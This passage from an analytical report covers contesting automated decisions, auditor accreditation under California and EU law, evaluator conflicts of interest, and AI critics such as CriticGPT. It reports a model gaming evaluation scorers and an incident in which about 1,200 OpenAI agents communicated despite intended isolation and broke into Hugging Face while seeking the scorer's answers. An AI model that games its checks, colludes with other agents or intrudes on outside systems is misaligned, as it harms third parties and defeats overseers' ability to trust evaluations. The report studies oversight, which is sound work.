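In trivial monitoring, the program calculates the same result whoever the officer is. Endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, where the program queries the officer, who acts as the oracle, once and returns her answer as the result. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, which allows any number of queries. In the formal model, the officer responds to the program's queries, but an officer who intervenes without being queried has the same effect on the calculation.

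In theory, a system could replace a series of questions with a single decision. For twenty yes-or-no questions, it could list all of the roughly one million possible sets of answers and let the officer choose one. No human could use such a list, so how the system divides up the officer's decision matters, in addition to how much formal power she has.

An officer who is free to choose may not use that freedom. If she approves everyone the program scores above 90 per cent and refuses everyone else, she is only carrying out its decision, and Chiodo and colleagues say this is a return to trivial monitoring. They want more involved interaction, in which the system might ask her whether an applicant's postcode is relevant, or what should replace a missing credit history. She would have to think about such questions. Their case is theoretical, though, and they list fatigue and accumulated bias among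 the risks. An officer with sixty applications to finish by five o'clock may well start answering the system's questions the same way for every applicant.

Repeated exchange also has a drawback that Chiodo and colleagues call unavoidable. Each question from the system reveals something about how it reaches its result, so the decision becomes easier to explain. But the more answers the officer gives, the harder it is to tell which of them, or which part of the program, caused a mistake. When the officer makes only one decision, at the end, it is clear what they did. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that an arrangement can make a decision easier to explain or make responsibility easier to assign, but not both.

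Responsibility may be assigned clearly but unfairly. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but warned the employee at the wheel only 0.2 seconds before. The employee had allegedly been watching a phone. Chiodo and colleagues recount that criminal and civil liability fell on the employee, even though the software had failed to recognise a person crossing the road and the company had a poor safety culture. The arrangement made it easy to identify the human's failure and overlook the others.

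"Unavoidable" also seems too strong. If the bank records every answer, somebody can rerun the program with one answer changed and see whether Lena still gets a refusal. This won't always work, because a different answer may lead to new questions that the officer never faced, and two answers may matter only in combination. But it would often identify the answer that made the difference and give Lena something specific to dispute.

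### When one firm's score settles another firm's decision

Lena's own rights depend partly on whether a human took part in the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids organisations to let software alone make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows such decisions if a contract requires them, if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

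The article doesn't specify what evidence the person needs or who should judge it. Freiesleben and colleagues quote two legal scholars who call the right to contest "barely articulated". The article also left a gap for decisions shared between two firms. The EU's Court of Justice addressed that gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company.

A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked for the data behind the score, SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. The banks could argue that a human employee made them. If both arguments had succeeded, the applicant would have had no automated decision to contest, even though an automated score had in practice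 determined the outcome.

The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so Article 22 still applies when an employee merely passes the score on. The Court was answering a German court's question about what Article 22 means, and it left that court to decide whether German law validly allowed the scoring. It therefore didn't find that SCHUFA had violated the article, although Chiodo and colleagues write that SCHUFA did.

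The ruling gives people like Lena somebody to dispute the score with, but she may still have to deal with two firms. If the stranger's debt is in the scoring company's records, that company has to correct them. Only the bank can take her new job contract into account, and a bank that follows the score closely enough to trigger the ruling is the least likely to look at the contract. The Court also didn't say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply, so a bank that overrules one score in twenty could claim that its employees make the real decisions.

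### What a bank has to explain

In February 2025, the Court ruled on the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment was unfavourable. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. If the firm believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

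The Court reasoned that people need an explanation to contest a decision. But it suggested that a firm might satisfy the duty by telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which the 2026 papers found poorly suited to contesting decisions. A firm could follow the Court's suggestion by telling Lena how a different income would have changed her result, while the stranger's debt stayed in her file. She would do better to use her separate GDPR rights to get a copy of her data and have errors corrected.

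Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to the rest of the evidence they need. The right to express a point of view plausibly covers overruling evidence. They also read the right to an explanation as covering what-if access and disagreement between models. This reading is weaker, partly because it relies on an introductory recital, which helps courts interpret the regulation but creates no duties itself. It would also require a bank to train extra models and let outsiders query them. The reply that a right to contest means little without evidence is a good reason to change the law, but it may not persuade a court that the law already requires this access.

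Article 86 of the AI Act covers cases that the GDPR's Article 22 misses, because it applies even if a human makes the final decision. It covers most of the AI systems the Act lists as high-risk, including those used for creditworthiness assessments. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, somebody who believes that a decision made with such a system has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, and it doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider the decision. Lena could learn that the score was decisive and still need another law to challenge it.

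### Disputing a credit report

Credit reports show how a standard document can support a dispute. In the United States, a lender that turns someone down because of a credit report must say which agency supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy, which lists each account, balance and missed payment. If she disputes an entry, the agency generally has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete anything it can't verify. She can recognise that a debt isn't hers without understanding the scoring formula.

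The best figures on how often this works are fairly old. For a 2012 report to Congress, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 1,001 consumers check their reports from the three national agencies and dispute any errors. Out of every 100 consumers:

- 26 found at least one error that might affect their credit score
- 21 got a change to at least one report after a dispute
- 13 saw their score change
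- 5 saw it change by more than 25 points

About four in five people who disputed an error got some correction, but only about half got a different score, and about one in five got a change of more than 25 points. Whether disputes usually succeed therefore depends on which of these counts as success. A member of the research team also guided each participant through the reports, an advantage most consumers lack.

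Corrections may also be incomplete. In a follow-up published in 2015, the FTC contacted 121 participants with unresolved disputes. Nearly 70 per cent still believed that some of the disputed information was wrong, and half of those planned to give up. Some may have been mistaken, but an error can also survive an investigation. An agency usually investigates by asking the company that supplied the entry to check its own records, and if those contain the same error, the company may confirm it.

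The credit report works well because each line is a factual claim that the consumer can check. It is much less useful for other kinds of evidence. An American consumer can add a short statement to her file, such as an explanation that she missed payments while in hospital, but the usual scoring models don't use it. The report also doesn't show whether an equally good model would have scored her differently. An employer or a benefits office could still copy the basic format at little cost by sending people the data it used about them and a form for corrections.

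### Lawyers and other helpers

Explanations can make people more confident without enabling them to contest an AI output. In *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), 24 people without technical training asked questions about an AI system, either one that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work or a health wristband for older people. Their confidence rose once they had answers, but they struggled to find the information they needed and to judge how well they understood it, and some tried to leave the understanding to someone else.

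Leaving a challenge to an AI output to somebody else is sensible if that person is competent. *Recognizing Lawyers as AI Creators and Intermediaries in Contestability* (Mansi and Riedl, 2024) describes lawyers as intermediaries who connect the harm a system has done with the people and institutions responsible for it. A friend with a computing degree might find the flaw in Lena's score, but a lawyer knows which firm owes her an answer and what will happen if it refuses to give one. Mansi and Riedl note that researchers have done little to find out what lawyers need from AI systems to do this work.

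*Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) notes that a harmed person's lawyer may be unable to audit the system or make sense of the raw audit data. It cites a study of American public defenders who had trouble building a case against forensic software even when they had evaluations of its performance, partly because they didn't know how its makers had developed it. Some defenders' offices employ analysts or share what they have learned with each other, but a lawyer who handles one AI case a year has no such support.

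Mansi and colleagues also distinguish information about the law from information that someone can use in a legal dispute. Telling Lena that she may contest the decision gives her only information about the law. To dispute the decision, her lawyer would need a dated record of the score, the data behind it and the officer's reason for following it, even if Lena never read that record. Companies have much more reason to design explanations for their paying customers, such as banks and hospitals, than for the people those customers turn down.

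A lawyer could cost more than Lena would gain from an 8,000-euro loan, so most people would be better served by a cheaper intermediary, such as a debt adviser, an ombudsman or the case worker whom Huang and Grote propose. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, asked 14 experts on AI regulation and design how a person could challenge a French algorithm that flags welfare recipients for possible fraud. One thought that people couldn't properly use the channels outside the courts without help. Another predicted that institutions that did this properly would be "submerged by requests". This is a reason for agencies to check the data before they make a decision, so that people have fewer errors to dispute.

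The experts also doubted that individual disputes could fix a system. If Lena has the stranger's debt removed, the next applicant with a common name may have the same problem. Someone who sees many cases, such as a debt advice charity, can notice that the same error recurs and bring a complaint about the matching procedure itself. The experts thought such collective challenges were still underexplored in EU law.

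### Does a human make the decision fairer?

Lawmakers treat human intervention as a protection for people like Lena, who may at least see decisions as fairer because of it. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied this at Delft University of Technology, using a system that the city of Amsterdam proposed for finding illegal holiday rentals. They interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes to holidaymakers, then ran an online experiment with 223 participants.

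Each participant read about a city that used either software alone or a human together with software. The researchers call this difference the decision-maker's "profile", a term that doesn't cover the official's age, training or experience here. The descriptions also varied in whether the software followed fixed rules or estimated probabilities, and whether it used public or non-public data. Participants then rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity, and the fairness of the whole process.

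Participants rated a human working with software as more able and more benevolent than software alone, and further analysis suggested that they also saw more integrity. Those who gave higher ratings for ability and integrity also tended to consider the process fairer. The type of software and the source of the data had no clear effect of their own on perceived integrity. According to Yurrita and colleagues, two earlier studies found no significant difference in perceived fairness between software alone and software with a human supervisor, so the benefit may depend on what the human does or how researchers describe that role.

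None of this shows that a human corrects more errors. The participants judged a description, not actual cases in which an official could clear a wrongly accused landlord. An official who approved every flag without looking could get the same ratings as one who inspected each home, if the description was the same. Good ratings could even do harm if people who trust the process are less likely to dispute a wrong decision.

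A city could measure corrected errors directly by investigating a random sample of the homes its software flags. It could then count how many wrong flags and how many correct flags the official had removed. The sample should include owners who never complained, because disputes cover only the errors that somebody noticed and had time to fight.

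## Who accredits outside evaluators, and what does accreditation guarantee?

When a city counts the errors in its own software's flags, the officials who chose the software have a reason to undercount them. The city could give the job to an *outside evaluator*, an organisation other than the developer that tests or audits an AI system and reports on it. A council member who can't check the software probably can't check the audit either, so she will look for a credential such as accreditation. *Accreditation* is formal recognition by an authorised body that a person or organisation meets set requirements, and its value depends on those requirements.

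### Four badges that look alike

An evaluator might say on its website that it is registered, that its staff are certified, that it is accredited, or that it has approved a well-known product. These are different achievements. The table's examples include ISACA, a professional body for computer system auditors, and DEKRA, a German testing company.

| Recognition | Who or what receives it | Example | What it tells a buyer |
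|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A business that offers audits | California's planned registry of AI auditors | Who the auditor is and which rules bind it |
| Certification | A person | ISACA's credential in AI auditing | The person passed an exam |
| Accreditation | An organisation | The Dutch Accreditation Council's recognition of DEKRA | The organisation can carry out a particular kind of assessment |
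| Product approval | An AI system | The certificate that the EU's AI Act requires for some biometric systems | The system met the listed requirements when somebody assessed it |

An accredited evaluator can't issue the certificates the AI Act requires until it is also designated a *notified body*. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that the Dutch accreditation council accredited DEKRA in March 2026 to assess biometric AI systems, but DEKRA has not announced its designation. The British Standards Institution (BSI) launched a similar service in October and is also waiting to be designated. Until it is, BSI can help a company prepare for the official assessment but can't carry it out.

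BSI launched two other schemes on the same day. One tests whether a finished chatbot gives correct and relevant answers. The other examines how a company manages a product's risks, and companies that pass receive a certificate and the BSI Mark of Trust. A company could manage its risks carefully and still sell a chatbot that is often wrong, so a buyer needs to know which assessment BSI carried out. BSI, which sells external validation, cites a survey in which 67 per cent of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. That extra trust is justified only if the leaders know what the validation covered.

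### Who may audit AI in California

California is the first American state to regulate who may audit AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to be registered with the state's Government Operations Agency from 1 January 2029. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This definition leaves out a lot of evaluation work. Someone who tests a model's abilities, such as whether it can write malware, may not have to register.

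To register, an auditor must submit its contact details, the California laws it audits under, any certifications it holds and a description of up to 500 words. It must also submit its standard operating procedure, which must name the standards it applies and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. It may redact trade secrets. The law doesn't require an exam or sample audit, and the agency must publish a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. Registration mainly gives the public a way to identify auditors and report misconduct. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal.

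The independence rules are stricter:

- An auditor can't audit a company if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count as such a relationship.
- It can't evaluate its own work, such as a process it designed for the company.
- Its staff can't seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on the audit.
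- It can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

Earlier versions of the bill also banned auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version dropped this ban. Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting instead of the bill's.

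An audit report must include:

- the scope and objectives
- the results and the documents that support them
- suggested remedies for each deficiency, where appropriate
- whether the company followed its own safety standards, as far as the audit covers them
- the limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access
- a signed and dated statement that the audit complied with the law

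The duty to state limitations could do a lot of good, because an overseer who reads only the results will assume the auditor saw everything. But the auditor delivers this report to the company it audited, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it, send it to the state or show it to the people who oversee the system. The auditor must keep the report for ten years, which helps an investigator who already suspects something. The law doesn't stop a company from ordering a second audit after a bad one and showing customers only the second report.

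### The voluntary tier

The second law, SB 813, creates a higher rank of auditor, the *independent verification organisation*. The Government Operations Agency will award this title to auditors that show expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing suitable measures and methods. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the law, the agency must also consider whether an applicant has qualified staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. It can suspend or remove an organisation for reasons including misleading reports, poor records and cybersecurity lapses.

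Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes his law as a voluntary framework. Auditors don't have to apply, and AI companies don't have to hire those that are accepted, or have any audit at all. But an audit may help a company if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, because an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

A legal summary on Mondaq says the clause's exact meaning is unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in the company's favour. The clause doesn't guarantee this, since it makes the fact of an audit relevant without mentioning the result. A company that commissioned an audit and fixed the problems it found could use it to show that it had been careful, but if the company ignored the findings, the injured person's lawyer could use the audit to show that the company knew about the danger. The clause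 also refers to the standard the auditor followed but not to the auditor's rank, so an audit by an ordinary registered auditor might count too.

The uncertainty could discourage companies from asking hard questions. A company's lawyer may advise it to keep the audit narrow, since a narrow audit can still be shown in court and is less likely to produce a damaging finding. An honest report would state the narrow scope, but a juror might not notice it.

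### What the governor's order changed

On 18 September, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which told the agency to work faster.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria for independent verification organisations | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Set up the registry of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban unregistered auditors from conducting covered audits | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

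Mondaq's summary gives 1 May 2027 for the registry in one passage and 1 December in another. The December date matches Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

The order also asked for recommendations on stronger laws by 16 November, including whether to place auditors inside the leading AI companies. The agency met the deadline with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Testing would become a duty rather than the choice that SB 813 leaves to companies.

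Under one further recommendation, the state would license verification organisations and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Under another, these organisations would have to give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites the Anadolu news agency. This would close the biggest gap in AB 1405, because an official with the power to act would see the same findings as the company.

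None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December. The next governor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but the statement CalMatters quotes doesn't mention auditors. The recommendations also cover only catastrophic risks, which state law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. A school's gun detector or a bank's credit model could be badly wrong for years without coming near that threshold. The report's co-authors argue that a system of credentialed auditors will make it easier to evaluate other harms later. This is plausible for the rules on independence, but the skills differ, since someone who can tell whether a model would help build a weapon may know little about credit files.

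### A duty to be audited

California's rules about who may audit don't guarantee any audits, because companies can decline them. Illinois requires audits, but a requirement alone guarantees only that somebody looked at the system. Unless the state also sets standards for auditors, companies will be tempted to hire whoever is cheapest or least curious.

The EU's AI Act requires outside evaluation and sets standards for the evaluators, but only for a few kinds of system. A national authority must check an organisation's independence and competence before designating it as a notified body. For biometric systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as face recognition in a crowd, the notified body reviews the technical documentation and the provider's quality management. Where applicable, it also examines the model and its datasets. If the system passes, the provider receives a certificate.

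A provider that fully applies the EU's harmonised standards can assess its own system instead of using a notified body. Those standards are late, so some providers may need a notified body when the assessment duty begins in December 2027, and there may be few to choose from. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority does the assessment in place of a notified body.

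Most other systems on the Act's high-risk list, including those for hiring, education and credit scoring, need only a self-assessment. The software that refused Lena's loan would therefore reach the market without an outside evaluator seeing it. A European certificate guarantees more than a Californian registration number, but it will benefit far fewer of the people affected by AI decisions.

### Paid by the company under test

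Both California laws let evaluators take money from the companies they assess. SB 813 requires reasonable market rates and forbids linking the fee to the result, but evaluators still have a reason to please companies that could hire them again. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state assembly member behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators were telling her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

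A simple calculation shows why the rule on fees isn't enough. Suppose a company hires an evaluator each year for the same fixed fee, and renews the contract with probability r. The expected number of contracts, including the first, is:

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If an evaluator that writes gentle reports has a 90 per cent chance of renewal each year and one that writes harsh reports has a 60 per cent chance, the first can expect ten contracts and the second 2.5. Both comply with SB 813 because they earn the same fee per report, but the gentle evaluator earns four times as much in total.

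Evaluators can lose access to models as well as money. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them. An evaluator with no access to new models has nothing to report on, regardless of who funds it. Placing evaluators inside a company would let them see more but would also make their work depend more on the company's goodwill.

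Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea the AI company Anthropic has also endorsed. Her organisation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) calls for an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. California's November report suggests considering whether state officials should assign evaluators to companies. If they did, r in the calculation above would no longer depend on how harsh the report is.

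Experimental evidence for this kind of reform comes from pollution auditing. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much assignment would achieve without the repeated measurements. Repeating measurements may be harder for an AI system whose developer controls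 access to it.

In a letter signed in September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators asked companies to admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as the companies' own safety staff, and leave them full editorial control. A company gains less by dropping the harshest group if others are also evaluating it, but only a legal duty would prevent it from dropping them all. However, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists to satisfy a law, and that evaluators then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes.

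### Institutions that expect mistakes

Even an evaluator with no conflict of interest will sometimes be wrong. Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, argues that laws on AI oversight should start from this assumption. Human overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and the AI Act gives little guidance on making their oversight effective. Laux borrows a solution from democracies, which limit terms of office, divide powers and let courts review decisions so that people can trust the institution without having to trust each person in it.

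He derives six principles for AI oversight: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. He writes about human oversight in general, but the principles apply easily to outside evaluators. A periodical mandate would require a company to change its evaluator every few years. Collective decisions would require a second evaluator to agree before a dangerous model is released, and justiciability would let someone challenge a bad audit before a court or tribunal.

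California has adopted parts of Laux's approach. An auditor must document the basis of its results, and the state can remove it from the registry. But the laws don't require rotation or a second opinion, and the public can't see the reports. The approach also has drawbacks. Each new evaluator has to learn an unfamiliar system, and two evaluators who use the same tests may make the same mistake, as two reviewers comparing the same pair of faces can. Rotation would probably work best if the new evaluator had to repeat part of the old one's work with a different method.

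### 391 employers, 18 audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain software in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check it every year for racial and gender bias. Employers must also post a summary of the results and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

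The study can't show whether the about 95 per cent of employers with missing reports broke the law. The law covers software only if it substantially assists or replaces an employer's own judgement, and the employer decides whether its software does. A company whose recruiters glance at every application can decide that the software merely helps them. An employer with no report may therefore use no such software, consider its software exempt, or be ignoring the law, and outsiders can't tell which. The researchers call this *null compliance*.

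The published audits may mislead as well. They report an *impact ratio*, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If the software selects 20 per cent of women and 25 per cent of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8. Perhaps hiring software is mostly fair by this measure. But employers with worse results have the strongest reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them, so the 18 employers that in effect volunteered their audits can't represent all 391.

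Enforcement didn't fill the gap. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller's office reported that the city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The obvious fix is to require every employer above a certain size to file a short statement saying whether it uses hiring software and, if it considers the software exempt, why. A false statement would then be an offence, and researchers could tell employers that don't use hiring software from those that had exempted themselves. California would need a similar requirement. Its registry will list auditors but not audits, so researchers there couldn't even repeat the New York count.

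### One model, three time horizons

Publishing a result doesn't settle what it means, because evaluators make choices that can change it enormously. METR is known for measuring *time horizons*. It gives a model many tasks and records how long each takes a skilled human. Then it fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

p(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−b(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a human needs, b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the model has a 50 per cent chance of success.

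In June 2026 METR published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated. A model cheats if it gets credit without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the program that scores it. METR had to decide how to count these attempts. Imagine ten attempts at long tasks, of which four succeed honestly, three cheat and three fail:

| How to count cheating | Success rate in this example | METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol |
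|---|---|---|
| As failure | 4 of 10, or 40% | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 4 of 7, or 57% | 71 hours |
| As success | 7 of 10, or 70% | Over 270 hours |

With the same ten attempts, the model scores below 50 per cent under the first rule and above it under the other two. A score above 50 per cent means the curve falls to 50 per cent only at longer tasks, which is how a change in scoring moved that point from 11 hours to more than 270.

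Counting cheating as failure makes sense because the model didn't do the work, but it might have succeeded honestly if the shortcut had been closed, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids that problem by assuming the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard. Counting cheating as success measures what the model can get past an automatic checker. An overseer who relies on such a checker might want to know this, but the result greatly overstates how much honest work the model can do.

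METR did not regard its June figures as robust, and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The two larger numbers therefore come mostly from the curve, which a reader who saw only "71 hours" could not know.

A standard reporting rule could require evaluators to list the same version of the time horizon first for every model, and to show the alternative versions and the share of attempts that involved cheating beside it. This would stop a developer from comparing its own model's most generous figure with a rival's strictest one. It would also give overseers the cheating rate, which may matter more to them than the time horizon. The rule couldn't determine which attempts count as cheating or reveal cheating that evaluators missed.

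### One model, two scores on the same day

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs a test called ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out how unfamiliar environments behave. People can solve all of the environments. On 3 September 2026 the foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The same model got both scores using different *harnesses*. A harness is the software that passes information to a model during a test and carries out its moves.

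The lower score came from the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The higher one came from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, the material available to it at each step. A long test produces more material than a model can use well, so the choice of what to keep can determine whether the model still has a record of what it has already tried.

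The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the like-for-like figure, while OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. Both scores are legitimate, but they serve different purposes. Comparing Astra with another company's model requires the lower score, because otherwise the comparison would include the harnesses too. The higher score is more useful to a safety official overseeing Astra with OpenAI's features switched on, since it is closer to what that system can do. An official who relied on the lower score could badly underestimate the system.

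A reporting rule would be simple here. Anyone who publishes a score should name the harness and its designer, and any score from a company's own tools should appear alongside the like-for-like score. A model card with a single line for accuracy would omit this information. Even with the rule, an overseer whose organisation has built a third harness would still have to test Astra in it or ask somebody else to.

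### Investigating an incident from the records

Evaluators also investigate incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* on 26 August, the same day OpenAI and Redwood Research, another outside organisation, published their own reports.

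METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. An outsider can't see this from the victim's side and needs the agents' own records, which the developer holds. METR was therefore more independent in interpreting the evidence than in obtaining it. One person reading 200 items an hour would need 350 hours, or almost nine working weeks, and METR's report appeared about six weeks after the attack. Investigators on that schedule have to divide the reading, take samples or let software do some of the sorting, and each of these can cause them to miss something.

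METR also judged the agents' motives, concluding that they seemed primarily to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and that stealing the answers was less important. The hedge is warranted because investigators can read what an agent wrote while planning, but this text isn't a complete or always reliable account of what caused its actions. METR's title also describes the investigation as brief, a limit that news reports about the number of agents could easily omit.

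In a standard incident report, the evaluator should therefore state who selected the records, whether it could ask for more, what share it read and how, and whether the developer could change the text before publication. AB 1405 similarly requires registered auditors to disclose material gaps in their evidence and access, but it covers compliance audits and may not apply to an investigation like METR's. Regulators most need these details when deciding whether to believe the explanation. An evaluator that depends on the developer for future records may hesitate to complain about those it has already received.

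### Does anyone test whether evaluators can explain?

An overseer who received METR's three time horizons would need someone to explain why they differ and which one matters for her decision. Neither California law requires evaluators to show they can do this. AB 1405 requires an audit team to have the knowledge and skills to perform the audit, and SB 813 calls for technical expertise. The AI Act's requirements for notified bodies cover matters such as independence, competence and confidentiality. ISACA's exam is multiple choice, so a candidate can pass it without explaining anything.

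This omission is understandable, because the company that receives an audit usually has its own specialists. But audits increasingly have other readers. If California adopts the November recommendations, state officials will receive unredacted findings and may have to decide within hours whether to shut down a model, and even a technically perfect report would be of little use if they misread it.

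The Government Operations Agency could add a test of how well evaluators explain results to non-specialists when it publishes its criteria in May 2027, since SB 813 sets only the minimum it must consider. It could give each applicant the same set of results, some of them ambiguous, and ask for a one-page summary for a non-specialist. Ten officials would read the summary and answer questions such as what the evaluator tested, what it couldn't examine, and whether a certain decision would be safe. The agency would score the applicant on the officials' answers, not on how much they liked the summary. Tests of facial examiners similarly measure performance on cases with known answers instead of counting training courses.

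Applicants would learn to write for such a test, and some might prepare one excellent page and then go back to writing unreadable reports. The agency could guard against this by picking a real report from each evaluator's files every year and testing it on new readers. AB 1405 already requires registered auditors to keep their reports for ten years, so the reports will exist, but the agency would need permission to see them.

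## Can another AI system act as the intermediary?

An evaluator who explains results to officials has to read them first, and there is often too much to read. METR's investigators faced more than 70,000 messages and files from OpenAI's agents. When OpenAI paid experienced programmers to review short pieces of code written by ChatGPT, the median review took about fifty minutes. At that speed, 1,000 reviews would take one person 21 working weeks. Even then, some of the programmers lacked the specialist knowledge to spot the mistakes.

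Another AI system can do part of this reading. It can point out faults in an output, argue against it, or describe the internal state of the model that produced it. The overseer then has less to read, but has to decide how far to trust the second system.

### A critic that comments on code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review code. Given a question and ChatGPT's answer, it quotes parts of the answer and comments on each. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a folder named "/safedir", and checked this by looking at the start of the file's path. CriticGPT commented that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass the check.

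The training had three steps:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one.
2. They ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug a good critique should catch.
3. A *reward model* learned to predict these rankings, and further training pushed CriticGPT towards critiques with high predicted rankings.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which developers also use to train chatbots. The inserted bugs made it easier for contractors to reject a critique that sounded expert but missed the problem.

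On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. CriticGPT also caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, partly because the humans made fewer comments. But it invented bugs more often. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of:

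reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more false ones. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting is best. Giving the critique to a human reviewer helped, because reviewers often deleted comments they disagreed with. Reviewers working with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than humans alone and invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone.

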